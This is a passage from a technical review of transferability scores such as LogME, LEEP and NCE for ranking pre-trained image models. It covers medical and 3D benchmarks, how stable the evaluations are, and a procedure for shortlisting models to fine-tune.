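| Domain and task | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.34 | -0.13 | 0.90 |
| Domain only | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Architecture only | -0.47 | -0.26 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

The formula suits k-NN, whose score is an accuracy, but it can reverse the order of networks under NCE and LEEP, which are never positive. For example, if the random network has an NCE of -4 and two pre-trained networks have -1 and -2, the formula gives -3 for the better network and -1 for the worse one. If Sorkhei and colleagues applied the formula as printed, this could explain the negative values of NCE and LEEP in the bottom row, and we could then learn little from those values about the scores themselves.

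The gain matters to someone deciding whether to use a pre-trained model at all. Claßen and colleagues point out that the usual scores don't show when pre-training is useless or harmful. On their three abdominal CT datasets, published networks trained only on the target data did slightly better than every pre-trained model they fine-tuned, although the training set-ups differed. A ranking of pre-trained models can't show this because it doesn't include networks trained from scratch.

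### Choosing models for medical images

Medical images are the most studied target unlike the pre-training data, although Hossain and colleagues note that researchers have examined the scores much less systematically on them than on natural images. Medical classes often differ by subtle changes in texture, whereas most ImageNet classes are whole objects.

In an early test published in 2023, Chaves and colleagues scored their ten ImageNet models before fine-tuning, then tested them on images from the same medical collections as well as on the second datasets described earlier. On brain tumours from the same collection, Kendall's tau was 0.58 for LogME, 0.27 for H-Score, 0.09 for LEEP and -0.18 for NCE. LogME was also among the best scores on breast tissue, but its correlation was negative on skin lesions. With only ten models, part of this inconsistency could be chance. ImageNet accuracy,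 which had predicted results on ordinary photographs, was not a strong predictor here either.

They tested two explanations for the failure. The first was the small number of classes, so they merged the 37 breeds in a pet dataset into cats and dogs. The correlations fell but stayed high, which suggests that having only two classes doesn't by itself make the scores fail. The second was the unfamiliar images, so they fine-tuned the models on the medical data before scoring them. Only NCE and LEEP did well, and they concluded that the change of domain contributes to the failure but isn't the main reason. The test is inconclusive, because scoring models that are already fine-tuned favours NCE and LEEP. Their study did not cover small samples, so its results are mainly about unfamiliar images.

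The kind of candidate pool matters a great deal. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues, 2024) compared two pools on 11 targets from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical image datasets. It used 100 training images per class and measured AUROC after full fine-tuning with a search over settings.

One pool had 14 candidates per target, all ResNet-18s that differed only in their pre-training dataset. The published weighted taus are positive on all 11 targets for both scores, averaging 0.34 for LogME and 0.35 for LEEP. These averages are modest, since a ranking that put the best model first and shuffled the other 13 would average about 0.36. ImageNet was the best source on seven of the targets, so ranking the ImageNet model highly could account for much of the agreement.

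The other pool had nine ImageNet models with different architectures. LogME's average fell to 0.04, and LEEP ranked the models backwards so often that Juodelyte and colleagues reversed its scores before reporting the results. After the reversal, its weighted tau was positive on ten of the 11 targets. The head's confidence may partly explain LEEP's backwards rankings, but N-LEEP, which doesn't use the head, also ranked the models backwards on seven targets. Juodelyte and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and take it as a sign that researchers don't yet understand transfer from photographs to medical images.

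A score that reliably ranked models in reverse order would be as useful as a correct one, but only if the user knew in advance to reverse it. The targets had few images, but small samples alone can't explain the failure across architectures, because correlations for the other pool were positive on the same images. On some targets, the choice of architecture hardly mattered. The best and worst architectures differed in AUROC by only 0.004 on blood cells and 0.007 on colon tissue.

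Juodelyte and colleagues also object to judging a model only by how well its features fit the target dataset. By that standard, the best model would be one pre-trained on the target dataset itself, although a model with broader pre-training often does better after fine-tuning. They call this problem self-source bias.

### Sample size and random seeds

Claßen and colleagues tested how much the choice of images changes a ranking. Their candidates were 13 ResNet-18s, one pre-trained on ImageNet and one on each of 12 MedMNIST datasets. They used eight of the medical datasets as targets and excluded the model pre-trained on the target, so each ranking had 12 candidates. For each target, they drew 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the training images with five random seeds, keeping the class proportions, and computed seven scores on every subset.

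With few images, the ranking depended heavily on the seed. LogME ranked a model pre-trained on blood cells first in four of the five smallest samples of breast ultrasound images and last in the fifth. H-Score was the least stable at every subset size.

LEEP was more stable on small datasets, but it ranked the blood-cell model last in all five samples, even though that model was third of 12 by AUROC and tied for second by accuracy after fine-tuning on the full dataset. Some of LEEP's stability may come from properties that don't change between samples, such as the number of source labels.

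H-Score is unstable on the smallest datasets because there are too many features for too few images. Even on the full breast ultrasound training set, shuffled labels would give an average H-Score of about 0.94 out of a possible 1 if all 512 features are independent.

Larger samples made the rankings more stable but not accurate. Even when the scores used all the training images, their rankings agreed poorly with the fine-tuned models' accuracy and AUROC on every target. One of these targets has 97,477 retinal scans, so small samples alone don't explain the poor agreement. Claßen and colleagues attribute it to the medical domain. That is plausible, but they had no photographic target for comparison, and all their candidate models share one architecture.

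The reference accuracies are another possible cause, since they also change with the training sample. Kendall's tau between the accuracy rankings from the two 5% fine-tuning samples is 0.67 on blood cells and about 0 on breast ultrasound, so no score could have agreed well with both rankings on breast ultrasound.

Even the reference accuracies from fine-tuning on the full training set look doubtful in places. On one set of abdominal CT slices, the ImageNet model reached 81.8% and 78.2% with the two 5% samples and 81.0% with the full training set. Twenty times as many images should have helped, so the fine-tuning probably went badly for this model. A transferability score that ranked the model highly would be counted as wrong, even if the model would have done well with better training.

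Always choosing the ImageNet model is a strong baseline in this study. The ImageNet model had the highest accuracy in 11 of the 16 combinations of target and 5% sample, and on average it was 1.0 points below the best model. With the full training sets, it was best on four of eight targets and averaged 2.3 points below the best. One of its largest gaps, 8.7 points, was on the CT slices with the doubtful result.

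### Three-dimensional scans

The most recent medical test uses models pre-trained on three-dimensional scans. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 candidates, 21 pre-trained encoders and two networks with random weights, on 14 tasks. Nine tasks are segmentation, two are classification, and three require predicting a number, such as a patient's age from a brain scan. The pre-trained models have no suitable source labels, so NCE and LEEP can't be used.

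On the five tasks without segmentation, LogME's average Kendall's tau was 0.055 and H-Score's was -0.025. Averaging LogME over four layers raised its tau to 0.105. Tang and colleagues computed the scores on at most 100 patients per task, so these tasks combine unfamiliar images with small samples. Even with the features reduced to at most 64 dimensions, as they were here, H-Score would reach about 65% of its maximum on 100 patients with shuffled labels. The results are therefore weak evidence about how H-Score would do with more scans.

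For segmentation, they compared the scores on four tasks and measured how much a user would lose by fine-tuning only the top candidate or the top three. The losses are in percentage points of Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The fixed order ranks the models by their average position on five other segmentation tasks.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Loss, top 1 | Loss, best of top 3 |
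|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | -0.11 | 5.00 | 1.53 |
| H-Score | -0.10 | 5.00 | 1.53 |
| GBC | -0.19 | 3.75 | 1.12 |
| Fixed order | 0.49 | 3.57 | 1.13 |
| InsightRank | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

A random shortlist of three models would lose 1.75 points on average, so using LogME or H-Score reduces the loss by only about 0.2 points. The fixed order does better without using any images from the new task. GBC has the lowest tau but a slightly smaller shortlist loss than the fixed order, so the two measures are only loosely related across these four tasks. The results for two of the tasks are provisional. Reviewers are still checking the coronary plaque labels, and in another set of heart scans, 44 of 546 series had no matching labels and were counted as containing nothing to find.

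InsightRank, Tang and colleagues' own method, compares the candidates in pairs, using a different property of the features for each combination of architectures, and ranks them by wins minus losses. Between a convolutional network and a transformer, the win goes to the one whose classes are *less* clearly separated, a direction Tang and colleagues chose during development. This rule resembles the reversed rankings across architectures in Juodelyte and colleagues' study. It may also be an indirect way of selecting convolutional networks, which beat transformers with the same pre-training in 57 of 70 comparisons.

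The segmentation rule was developed without the four tasks in the table, so its small losses there are encouraging. On the five tasks used to develop it, its average tau was 0.35, but its top three models never included the best one.

The networks with random weights again show why the gain from pre-training matters. The convolutional one ranked second of 23 at predicting age from brain scans, ahead of all seven networks of the same design pre-trained on the full collection of about 114,000 head-and-neck scans. It ranked near the bottom at segmenting kidneys and their tumours.

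Segmentation is a further problem for LogME because it treats the points of a scan as separate examples and ignores where they lie. In *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead take small regions around the boundaries between tissues and link the points in each region by the shortest network of connections in feature space. They then calculate the share of links that join different tissues. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest point has an error rate on those points of at most about twice this share. Their full score combines this share with a similar comparison over the whole scan. On seven segmentation tasks, the full score's average weighted tau was 0.36 higher than that of the best earlier score.

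## Why studies disagree about the best score

The early papers disagree about which score is best, and Agostinelli and colleagues list two cases. NCE beat LEEP in the LogME paper but lost to LEEP in the LEEP paper and in a 2021 paper on OTCE, a score that also uses the source data. LogME beat LEEP in the LogME paper but lost to LEEP in the paper that introduced GBC.

Bugs and differences in what the papers tested explain some of the disagreement. Both contradictions involve the LogME paper's results for LEEP, and You and colleagues later reported that bugs had affected that paper's LEEP and NCE results. The LEEP paper mostly ranked target tasks for a fixed model, where LEEP and NCE were nearly level, and it had only one experiment on choosing a model, while the LogME paper had 19.

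NCE outperforms LEEP in most later comparisons of models on the same dataset, including the ZooD study and the architecture tests by Sorkhei and colleagues.

### Changing one part of a study at a time

Agostinelli and colleagues define each experiment by the choice of candidate pool, target dataset and measure of agreement. In each one, they rank five scores (H-Score, LEEP, N-LEEP, LogME and GBC) by how well they predict accuracy after full fine-tuning. They did not include NCE.

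"How Stable Are Transferability Metrics Evaluations?" reports about 715,000 experiments. For image classification, the researchers fine-tuned 19 convolutional ImageNet models on nine target datasets, then formed all 11,628 possible pools of 14 models. With nine targets and four measures (Pearson correlation, Kendall's tau, weighted tau and relative top-1 accuracy), this gives about 418,000 experiments from only 171 pairs of model and dataset. For semantic segmentation, they trained one architecture on each of 17 datasets. Each dataset then served as the target for pools of 11 of the other 16 models, which adds about 297,000 experiments.

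To measure how much one choice matters, they take all pairs of experiments that differ only in that choice. Call this set of pairs $P$, and let $O_i$ be the ranking of the five scores in experiment $i$. The setup stability is the average Kendall's tau between the two rankings in each pair:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\tau(O_i,\,O_j).$$

A value of 1 means the change never affects the order of the scores, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated on average.

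| What changes | Image classification | Semantic segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Measure of agreement | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Candidate pool | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Five scores form ten pairs, so a stability of 0.62 means that a new target dataset reverses the order of about two pairs on average. For segmentation, it reverses about four. For example, LEEP consistently beat LogME when the segmentation target was aerial photographs but consistently lost to it when the target was underwater photographs.

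The candidate pool seems to matter least, but these experiments changed it only slightly. Two pools of 14 drawn from the same 19 models differ in at most five. All 19 are convolutional networks with the same pre-training data, so the 0.80 is weak evidence of what would happen if someone replaced the whole pool with a different kind of model.

The choice of agreement measure also affects which score ranks best. The next table gives the percentage of classification experiments in which each score was the best of the five.

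| Score | Weighted tau | Kendall's tau | Pearson | Relative top-1 accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-LEEP | 80 | 91 | 93 | 30 | 73 |
| LogME | 8 | 5 | 2 | 53 | 17 |
| GBC | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| H-Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| LEEP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

N-LEEP wins easily on the three correlations, but LogME more often picks the most accurate model, so someone who will fine-tune only one model could reasonably prefer LogME. LogME's lead may depend on how the researchers broke ties, because two scores that pick the same model tie on relative top-1 accuracy, yet the win rates for that measure add up to 100%. Win rates also ignore margins. LEEP could have a win rate of 1% even if it were a close second in every other comparison.

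For segmentation, the order was very different. LogME was the best score in 56% of the experiments, H-Score in 18%, GBC in 13%, LEEP in 9% and N-LEEP in 4%. These models shared an architecture and differed in their training data, so both the task and the kind of model pool had changed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Agostinelli and colleagues also ranked target tasks for one fixed model, and GBC did best. When the number of classes varied between tasks, LogME had an average weighted tau of -0.78. When every task used half of the classes in its dataset, LogME rose to 0.46, ahead of LEEP's 0.42. Much of this difference is probably because having more classes tends to raise LogME and lower accuracy. LogME could therefore rank as the worst score or a decent one depending only on how a study sampled the classes.

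### A fixed order on the usual benchmark

Many papers test new scores on almost the same pool of 11 convolutional ImageNet models: four ResNets, three DenseNets, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. In October 2025, Singh and colleagues compared six scores on this pool with a fixed ranking of the models that ignores the target dataset. The ranking starts with ResNet-152, alternates between DenseNets and ResNets from large to small, and ends with the two small networks designed for phones. The table gives weighted tau for this ranking and four of the scores.

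| Dataset | Fixed order | LogME | H-Score | N-LEEP | GBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.60 | -0.51 | -0.12 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.76 | -0.02 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| DTD | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.84 | -0.15 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

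The fixed order was best on five datasets and tied with H-Score on CIFAR10. It works because the same few models lead on almost every dataset, with ResNet-152 first on eight of the benchmark's ten. A score that put the best of 11 models first and ordered the rest at random would average 0.40, so ranking ResNet-152 first could account for much of LogME's 0.57.

However, Singh and colleagues wrote the order for this pool, to exploit a ranking they already knew. Sorting the models by size alone would not produce the same order. DenseNet-201 comes second although it has fewer parameters than ResNet-34, which comes seventh. Inception v3 has more parameters than ResNet-34 but comes ninth. The 0.91 is therefore not a fair estimate of how well a fixed order would do on a new pool.

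Fixed model rankings taken from other datasets avoid this objection. Such rankings beat LogME on TerraIncognita and on Tang and colleagues' medical segmentation tasks, but LogME did better on PACS.

The objection also does not weaken the main criticism of the benchmark. A single ranking of the models can fit all six datasets this well only if their order is almost the same on each. A high correlation on such a pool of models is weak evidence that a score identifies which model suits a particular dataset, because a score could do just as well by ranking the same models highest every time.

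Singh and colleagues find similar patterns outside this benchmark. On the LogME paper's language tasks, RoBERTa was always the most accurate model. In a study comparing small and base-sized vision transformers, the base-sized ViT-B came first on 8 of 11 tasks.

They then removed the two largest ResNets and the two largest DenseNets, one at a time, to see how much the scores depended on them. Most correlations fell sharply. With seven models left, every score's correlation was below 0.6 on every dataset except DTD and Pets. For each score, removing a single model caused a steep drop on at least one dataset.

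This shows that the published correlations depend on a few large models, but it doesn't cleanly test how well the scores choose among models of similar accuracy. The remaining seven still include two ResNets and the two phone networks, which are usually the least accurate. Correlations also vary more by chance in a smaller pool.

Across the benchmark, the differences between models' scores also mostly correlated weakly with the differences in their accuracy. The correlation was stronger for LogME on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and Food, at least among the top models. On Aircraft, higher N-LEEP scores went with lower accuracy.

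### The same score with different results

The benchmark also conflicts with earlier results for the same scores. The GBC paper reports an average weighted tau of 0.47 for GBC and 0.22 for H-Score, while Singh and colleagues found 0.01 for GBC and 0.55 for H-Score. The model pools and datasets only partly overlap, and the programs may differ too, so comparing the two papers doesn't show which difference matters most.

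The LogME paper used almost the same networks as this benchmark and shares five datasets with it. In that paper, LogME's weighted tau was 0.54 on Aircraft, 0.48 on DTD and 0.58 on Pets, compared with 0.41, 0.66 and 0.41 in the newer benchmark. On the two CIFAR datasets, the values differ by about 0.07.

The measured accuracies must also have differed between the studies. In the LogME paper, Inception v3 was one of the two strongest models. Singh and colleagues' fixed order ranks it ninth of 11, and that order fits their accuracies on DTD almost perfectly. Different image sizes could be the reason. A transferability score can't match both sets of accuracies when they rank the same network so differently.

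Researchers also calculate the scores in different ways. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* shows how much this can matter for video.

The 2025 paper ranked models for two sets of surgical videos and combined several LogME values into one score per model. On the AutoLaparo videos, Kendall's tau was 0.83 using the mean of those values and 0.70 using the maximum. Even with the mean, the Pearson correlation was only 0.63. TransRate tended to rank the stronger models lower.

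When a task is to predict a number, LogME can use the target directly, but H-Score, GBC and N-LEEP need classes. Tang and colleagues therefore split each target, such as a patient's age, into five equal groups for those three scores. This discards the differences within each group, so the comparison with LogME partly depends on the grouping.

### Other pre-training data and head-only training

Most of these tests use models pre-trained on ImageNet. In *Benchmarking Transferability*, Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) also trained the same 11 architectures on four smaller datasets and tested a pool of self-supervised models. The table gives LogME's average weighted tau over up to 11 target datasets.

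| Pre-training data | 11 architectures, full fine-tuning | 11 architectures, head only | Self-supervised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.534 | 0.501 | 0.411 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.261 | 0.201 | 0.352 |
| Caltech101 | 0.214 | 0.198 | 0.312 |
| Caltech256 | 0.385 | 0.295 | 0.218 |
| Flowers102 | 0.395 | 0.384 | 0.412 |

With full fine-tuning, LogME did best on the ImageNet versions of the 11 architectures. Pre-training on Caltech101 instead of ImageNet lowered its correlation on eight of the ten targets that both rows share. But the ImageNet row uses the benchmark pool in which a fixed order of models does so well. Large networks may have less of an advantage after training on a small dataset such as Caltech101, which has about 9,000 images. If so, LogME's correlation may have fallen because network size became a weaker predictor of accuracy. This is a guess, because Kazemi and colleagues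 did not compare their results with a fixed order.

Every score's correlation fell when the pool contained only smaller models. This fits the results of removing the large ResNets and DenseNets.

The head-only results are surprising because LogME assumes fixed features and should suit this kind of training. Its average over the five sources was 0.316, slightly below the 0.358 for full fine-tuning. However, Kazemi and colleagues trained for only two passes through the data. After such short training, accuracy depends partly on how quickly a head learns, which can vary with the scale of the features, and LogME ignores that scale. The result is therefore weak evidence against using LogME for fully trained linear heads, where it did well on most of the ZooD study's datasets.

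Kazemi and colleagues also propose a score that needs no target labels. They train the model for two epochs using its own predictions as labels, then measure how far the weights move. A smaller change predicts better transfer. With head-only training, this score averaged 0.387 and SFDA averaged 0.374, a difference too small to establish that the new score is better.

The paper's claim that its score is the best for the 11 architectures pre-trained on Caltech101 is doubtful. It reports averages of 0.251 for its own score and 0.211 for SFDA, but the ten values it lists for SFDA average 0.323.

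### Pools with vision transformers

Newer pools avoid some of the benchmark's problems, and LogME does much worse on them. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *Occam's model*, fully fine-tuned seven small networks, all vision transformers or hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks. Their seven target datasets cover bacteria, flowers, sports, plant diseases, textures, cars and aerial scenes. The table gives the average weighted tau for this pool, for the same pool with 40 images per class, and for six larger models.

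| Score | Small models | Small models, 40 images per class | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | -0.33 | -0.19 | -0.29 |
| N-LEEP | -0.39 | -0.30 | Not reported |
| TransRate | 0.38 | 0.23 | -0.02 |
| INT | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

These tests did not include NCE, LEEP or H-Score. For the small models, LogME's correlation was negative on six of the seven datasets. N-LEEP's was negative on all seven, although it had performed best in most of the classification experiments with convolutional networks.

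The seven datasets provide less evidence than seven independent tests would. LogME, SFDA, TransRate and INT each have the same correlation on flowers as on sports, which suggests that the models rank the same on both. A score that ranks one architecture too high can do so on every dataset.

Some of the measured accuracies are also doubtful. Two of the larger models reached only 10% to 35% accuracy on some datasets, possibly because their fine-tuning failed. The learning rates came from a search designed for the older pool of convolutional models.

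INT, the new score in *Occam's model*, is the average distance between images of different classes. With $f_i$ for the features of image $i$ and $n_a$ for the number of images in class $a$,

$$\text{INT} = \frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{1}{n_a n_b}\sum_{y_i=a}\sum_{y_j=b}\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert .$$

In the earlier one-feature example, the cats at 1 and 3 and the dogs at 7 and 9 give an INT of 6. If the cats are at 1 and 7 and the dogs at 3 and 9, the classes overlap and INT falls to 4. Multiplying those overlapping features by 10 raises INT to 40, although the classes are no easier to separate. INT can therefore rank a model higher just because its features have large values. Its good results may partly come from ranking certain models highly whatever the dataset, and Singh and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed ranking on this pool. They note that on the older pool, ranking the models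 by their number of features already gives a positive correlation.

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) covers a much larger pool of 170 vision models from 36 families, including the self-supervised transformers DINOv2 and DINOv3. Of the four scores, the study includes only LogME. LogME ranks the DINOv2 family first of 36 on flowers and second on CIFAR-10, but 12th on pets. It ranks DINOv3 ninth on both flowers and CIFAR-10, and 33rd on pets.

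These rankings can't show whether LogME works for modern encoders, because Raju uses LogME itself as the measure of transferability. Raju also trained linear heads on random halves of each model's features. Models with higher LogME scores had more consistent accuracy across the halves, but a model can be consistent without being the most accurate.

### Different architectures or different training data

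LogME tends to do better when the candidates differ in their training data than when they differ only in architecture. In *Occam's model*, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned five of their architectures on four other datasets to make a mixed pool of 24 models. LogME's average weighted tau on three targets was 0.395 for this pool, compared with -0.33 for the pool of small ImageNet models. Juodelyte and colleagues' two medical pools show the same pattern. This pattern also fits LogME's success in Agostinelli and colleagues' segmentation experiments, where all the models had the same architecture.

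A plausible reason is that models with the same architecture produce features with the same number of dimensions and a similar structure, so differences in LogME are more likely to reflect how well the features suit the target. The pattern has exceptions. Claßen and colleagues compared only ResNet-18s, each with different pre-training data, yet LogME agreed poorly with the models' accuracy on every medical target.

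### The causes in order of size

No study has measured all the causes of disagreement on the same scale. But LogME appears in most of the comparisons, so its correlations give a rough ranking of the causes.

| What changes | LogME's correlation | Difference | Can a user control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes when ranking tasks: varied or fixed | -0.78 or 0.46 | 1.2 | Not relevant to choosing a model |
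| Candidate pool: 11 convolutional networks or seven small transformers and hybrids | 0.57 or -0.33 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Target dataset, with the same 11 networks | 0.39 to 0.85 | 0.5 | No |
| Pre-training data: ImageNet or Caltech101 | 0.53 or 0.21 | 0.3 | Partly |
| Measure of agreement: Kendall's tau or Pearson | 0.83 or 0.63 | 0.2 | Yes |
| New accuracy measurements on DTD | 0.48 or 0.66 | 0.2 | Partly |
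| Combining scores by mean or maximum | 0.83 or 0.70 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning or two epochs of head-only training | 0.36 or 0.32 | Under 0.1 | Yes |

The order is approximate. The two pools in the second row also had different target datasets, so the pool may not explain the whole difference. Agostinelli and colleagues ranked the target dataset first, the measure second and the pool third in their controlled experiments, but they never replaced more than five models in a pool.

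Users can choose which models to consider, and they can rule out any that are too large or too slow before computing scores. They can also judge a study by the measure that fits their decision, such as selection loss if they will fine-tune only one model. They can choose pre-training data only by choosing among published models, and the accuracies they measure will depend on how carefully they fine-tune. The task fixes the target dataset, and a score that does well on average over other datasets may still rank models poorly on that one.

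## A procedure for shortlisting models

A score that is too unreliable to pick the best model can still narrow a pool to a few candidates worth fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the whole shortlist takes more compute than fine-tuning only the top-scoring model, but a ranking mistake then matters only if it keeps every good model off the shortlist.

### The steps

1. Set a size budget. Remove every model that is too large or slow for its eventual use, and decide how many models there is time to fine-tune. The scores ignore running costs, and large models often rank highly, so they could fill the shortlist with models nobody can use.

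2. Run the labelled target images through each backbone once and store the features. Use the image size and pixel scaling from the model's own pre-training. If the model has a head, store its probabilities too. For the 24,788 images of TerraIncognita and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the features take about 200 megabytes, and all the scoring can reuse them.

3. Split the images to match the intended use. If the test domain will be new, hold out one whole training domain at a time. Otherwise a random split is enough, but near-duplicates, such as successive frames from one camera, should stay on the same side. If they don't, k-NN accuracy will be too high.

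4. Compute k-NN accuracy and one feature score. In a pool of mixed architectures, k-NN deserves more weight, while LogME tends to do better when the models differ mainly in their pre-training data. The number of neighbours should be small if the classes are small. Renggli, Susano Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Which Model to Transfer?*, used one neighbour and found no significant advantage in using three.

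5. If time allows, train a linear head on each model's stored features and measure its accuracy on the held-out part. Renggli and colleagues found k-NN about as good as this linear probe on half of their datasets and slightly worse on the other half.

6. Repeat the scoring on about five random subsets with the same class proportions. This needs no new passes through the backbones. Rank the models by their average position, and note how often each one reaches the top three.

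7. Keep about three models. Give one of the places to the model with the best record on other datasets, in case the scores fail on this one. Keep more if the images are unlike the pre-training data.

8. Fine-tune the shortlisted models, with the same search over training settings for each, and choose by validation accuracy. For a new test domain, the validation images should come from a held-out training domain. With 200 validation images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so if two models are closer than that, the cheaper one is a reasonable choice.

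### When to add NCE or LEEP

NCE and LEEP are worth adding when all the candidates are classifiers with the same source labels and those labels resemble the target classes, such as ImageNet classifiers for a task with household objects. They add negligible computation because they can be calculated from the stored probabilities. NCE is safer when the models come from many places, since rescaling a model's classification head doesn't change its NCE score.

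NCE and LEEP cannot score a model that has no classification head, and they cannot be used for a task with numerical targets. If only some of the candidates have heads, the two scores can rank those models against each other, but they are not a reason to drop the rest. On TerraIncognita, the most accurate model is a CLIP encoder without a head, so shortlisting by NCE or LEEP alone would lose at least 2.7 points, however well the scores ranked the other models.

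### What shortlisting saves

Dong and colleagues scored 35 models on PACS in 0.27 GPU hours, while training heads for all of them took 2,662. They describe this as a 9,859-fold speed-up, but the user still has to train the shortlisted models. At the average of 76 GPU hours per model, training three takes about 228 hours, so the whole procedure is about 12 times faster than training all 35.

If scoring the whole pool costs $s$, training one model costs $c$, and the user trains $K$ of the $M$ models, the saving is

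$$\frac{Mc}{s+Kc} < \frac{M}{K}.$$

With three models shortlisted out of 35, the time saving can't exceed 11.7-fold, even if scoring takes no time. On DomainNet, scoring took 11.24 hours, about 40 times as long as on PACS, yet the saving would still be 11.6-fold. When scoring takes so little of the total time, making the score more accurate helps more than making it faster.

Tang and colleagues recorded a similar saving with three-dimensional medical scans. Fine-tuning all 23 candidates on seven segmentation tasks took 1,820 hours. Extracting features from every candidate took 12 hours and fine-tuning three took 246. The total of 258 hours is about a seventh of the time, but it excludes computing the scores from the features.

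The PACS comparison also makes head training look slower than it needs to be. Dong and colleagues don't say whether they reused stored features, but their timings suggest that they didn't. At least 120 runs per model in 76 hours works out to at most 38 minutes per run, or about 0.46 seconds for each of 5,000 training steps. Even if their validation method needed 300 runs, a step would take 0.18 seconds, whereas a step on stored features should take closer to a millisecond. One likely reason for the difference is that the DomainBed protocol they followed randomly crops and recolours the training images, so the features have to be computed again each time.

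If each step takes a millisecond, 120 runs on stored features would take roughly ten minutes per model, or about six hours for all 35. But most users don't need 120 runs, and trying a few settings on one split would take under a minute per model. Using stored features means giving up the random changes to the images, which might reduce accuracy somewhat. Renggli and colleagues note that training a linear layer typically needs much less computation than passing the images through the network.

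Someone who only plans to train a linear head therefore has little use for a transferability score, because they can train a head for every candidate and choose by validation accuracy. The scores are more useful before full fine-tuning, but even then a linear probe is an alternative that takes little more compute.

### A selection on TerraIncognita

The scores published by Dong and colleagues can be used to test a shortlist of three models on TerraIncognita. The table gives each model's linear-probing accuracy, averaged over the four camera locations. The selection loss is calculated for the best model on each shortlist.

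| Ranking | Top three models and their accuracy (%) | Selection loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s (31.9 and 26.7), self-supervised ResNet-50 (23.2) | 8.1 |
| ZooD | Swin-B (37.3), two ResNeXt-101s (35.4 and 28.8) | 2.7 |
| k-NN | CLIP ViT-B/16 (40.0), self-supervised ResNet-50 (18.4), Swin-B (37.3) | 0 |
| Random | Any three | 7.4 on average |

LogME's shortlist is slightly worse than a random one. The k-NN shortlist contains the best model, but its second choice is the fourth-worst in the pool. Including that model would waste one training run but wouldn't reduce the user's final accuracy. Without CLIP in the pool, the k-NN shortlist would still contain the best remaining model, Swin-B, while LogME's would lose 5.4 points.

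Part of the difference probably comes from holding out whole locations, which k-NN and ZooD did and LogME did not.

Giving one place on the shortlist to a model with a good record would also have helped. CLIP and Swin-B tied for first on NICO-Animals, with 97.5%. Replacing LogME's third choice with Swin-B would have cut the loss from 8.1 points to 2.7, and replacing it with CLIP would have eliminated the loss.

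These losses hold only if the user picks the best model on the shortlist, and validation accuracy may not identify that model for a new location. They also apply only to linear probing.

### Warning signs

The clearest sign of an unreliable ranking is that it changes with the random subset, as LogME's did in Claßen and colleagues' breast ultrasound tests. If the top three models keep changing, the ranking is mostly noise, and a fixed order based on results from other datasets is safer.

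A score can't separate the models if nearly all of them are close to its maximum, which is the number of classes minus one for H-Score and 0 for NCE. The user can check a score by shuffling the labels and computing it again. If it hardly falls, it is weak evidence of how well a model will transfer. The user should also discard any value outside the score's possible range.

Kendall's tau between the scores and the models' parameter counts shows how closely the ranking follows model size. A ranking that merely follows size may still be right, because large models are often the most accurate, but it adds nothing to a list sorted by size, which can be made without any images. The same check is worth doing with the number of features, which can inflate H-Score.

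A cut-off between models with nearly equal scores is arbitrary. On TerraIncognita, the third-ranked model had a LogME score of 0.323 and the fourth had 0.322, but the fourth was 5.5 points more accurate. If there is no clear gap in scores at the planned cut-off, the user can extend the shortlist to the next gap or break the tie with k-NN accuracy.

### Tests of two-stage selection

Renggli and colleagues tested shortlists with 46 models on 19 tasks, including photographs, medical and satellite images, and artificial scenes. Each task had 800 training and 200 validation images. They fully fine-tuned every model on every task, so they could calculate what each shortlist would have lost. Their measure, relative regret, is the share of errors that the user could have avoided by choosing the best model in the pool:

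$$\frac{T_{\text{best}} - T_{\text{shortlist}}}{1 - T_{\text{shortlist}}}.$$

Here $T_{\text{shortlist}}$ is the accuracy of the best model on the shortlist. If it is 80% and the best model in the pool reaches 90%, the relative regret is 50%.

The pool included 16 "experts", ResNet-50s each trained on a different part of a large dataset, such as pictures of plants or mammals. A fixed order, led by the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy, can't pick the right expert for each task. When the pool contained only experts, or only models no larger than a ResNet-50, relative regret was above 25% on about 30% of the datasets. A fixed order that works for large models may therefore be a poor guide for anyone limited to small ones.

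Linear probing was better at finding the experts, but it did poorly when the candidates were different architectures trained on the same ImageNet data. LogME has shown a similar weakness.

Because each method failed on some pools, Renggli and colleagues recommend combining them. They shortlist the first model in the fixed order and fill the remaining places with the models that have the best linear probes. With two places and all 46 models, this did significantly better than choosing both models by linear probing. It sometimes did worse in the restricted pools, but usually only slightly. Using k-NN instead of linear probing gave consistently weaker results.

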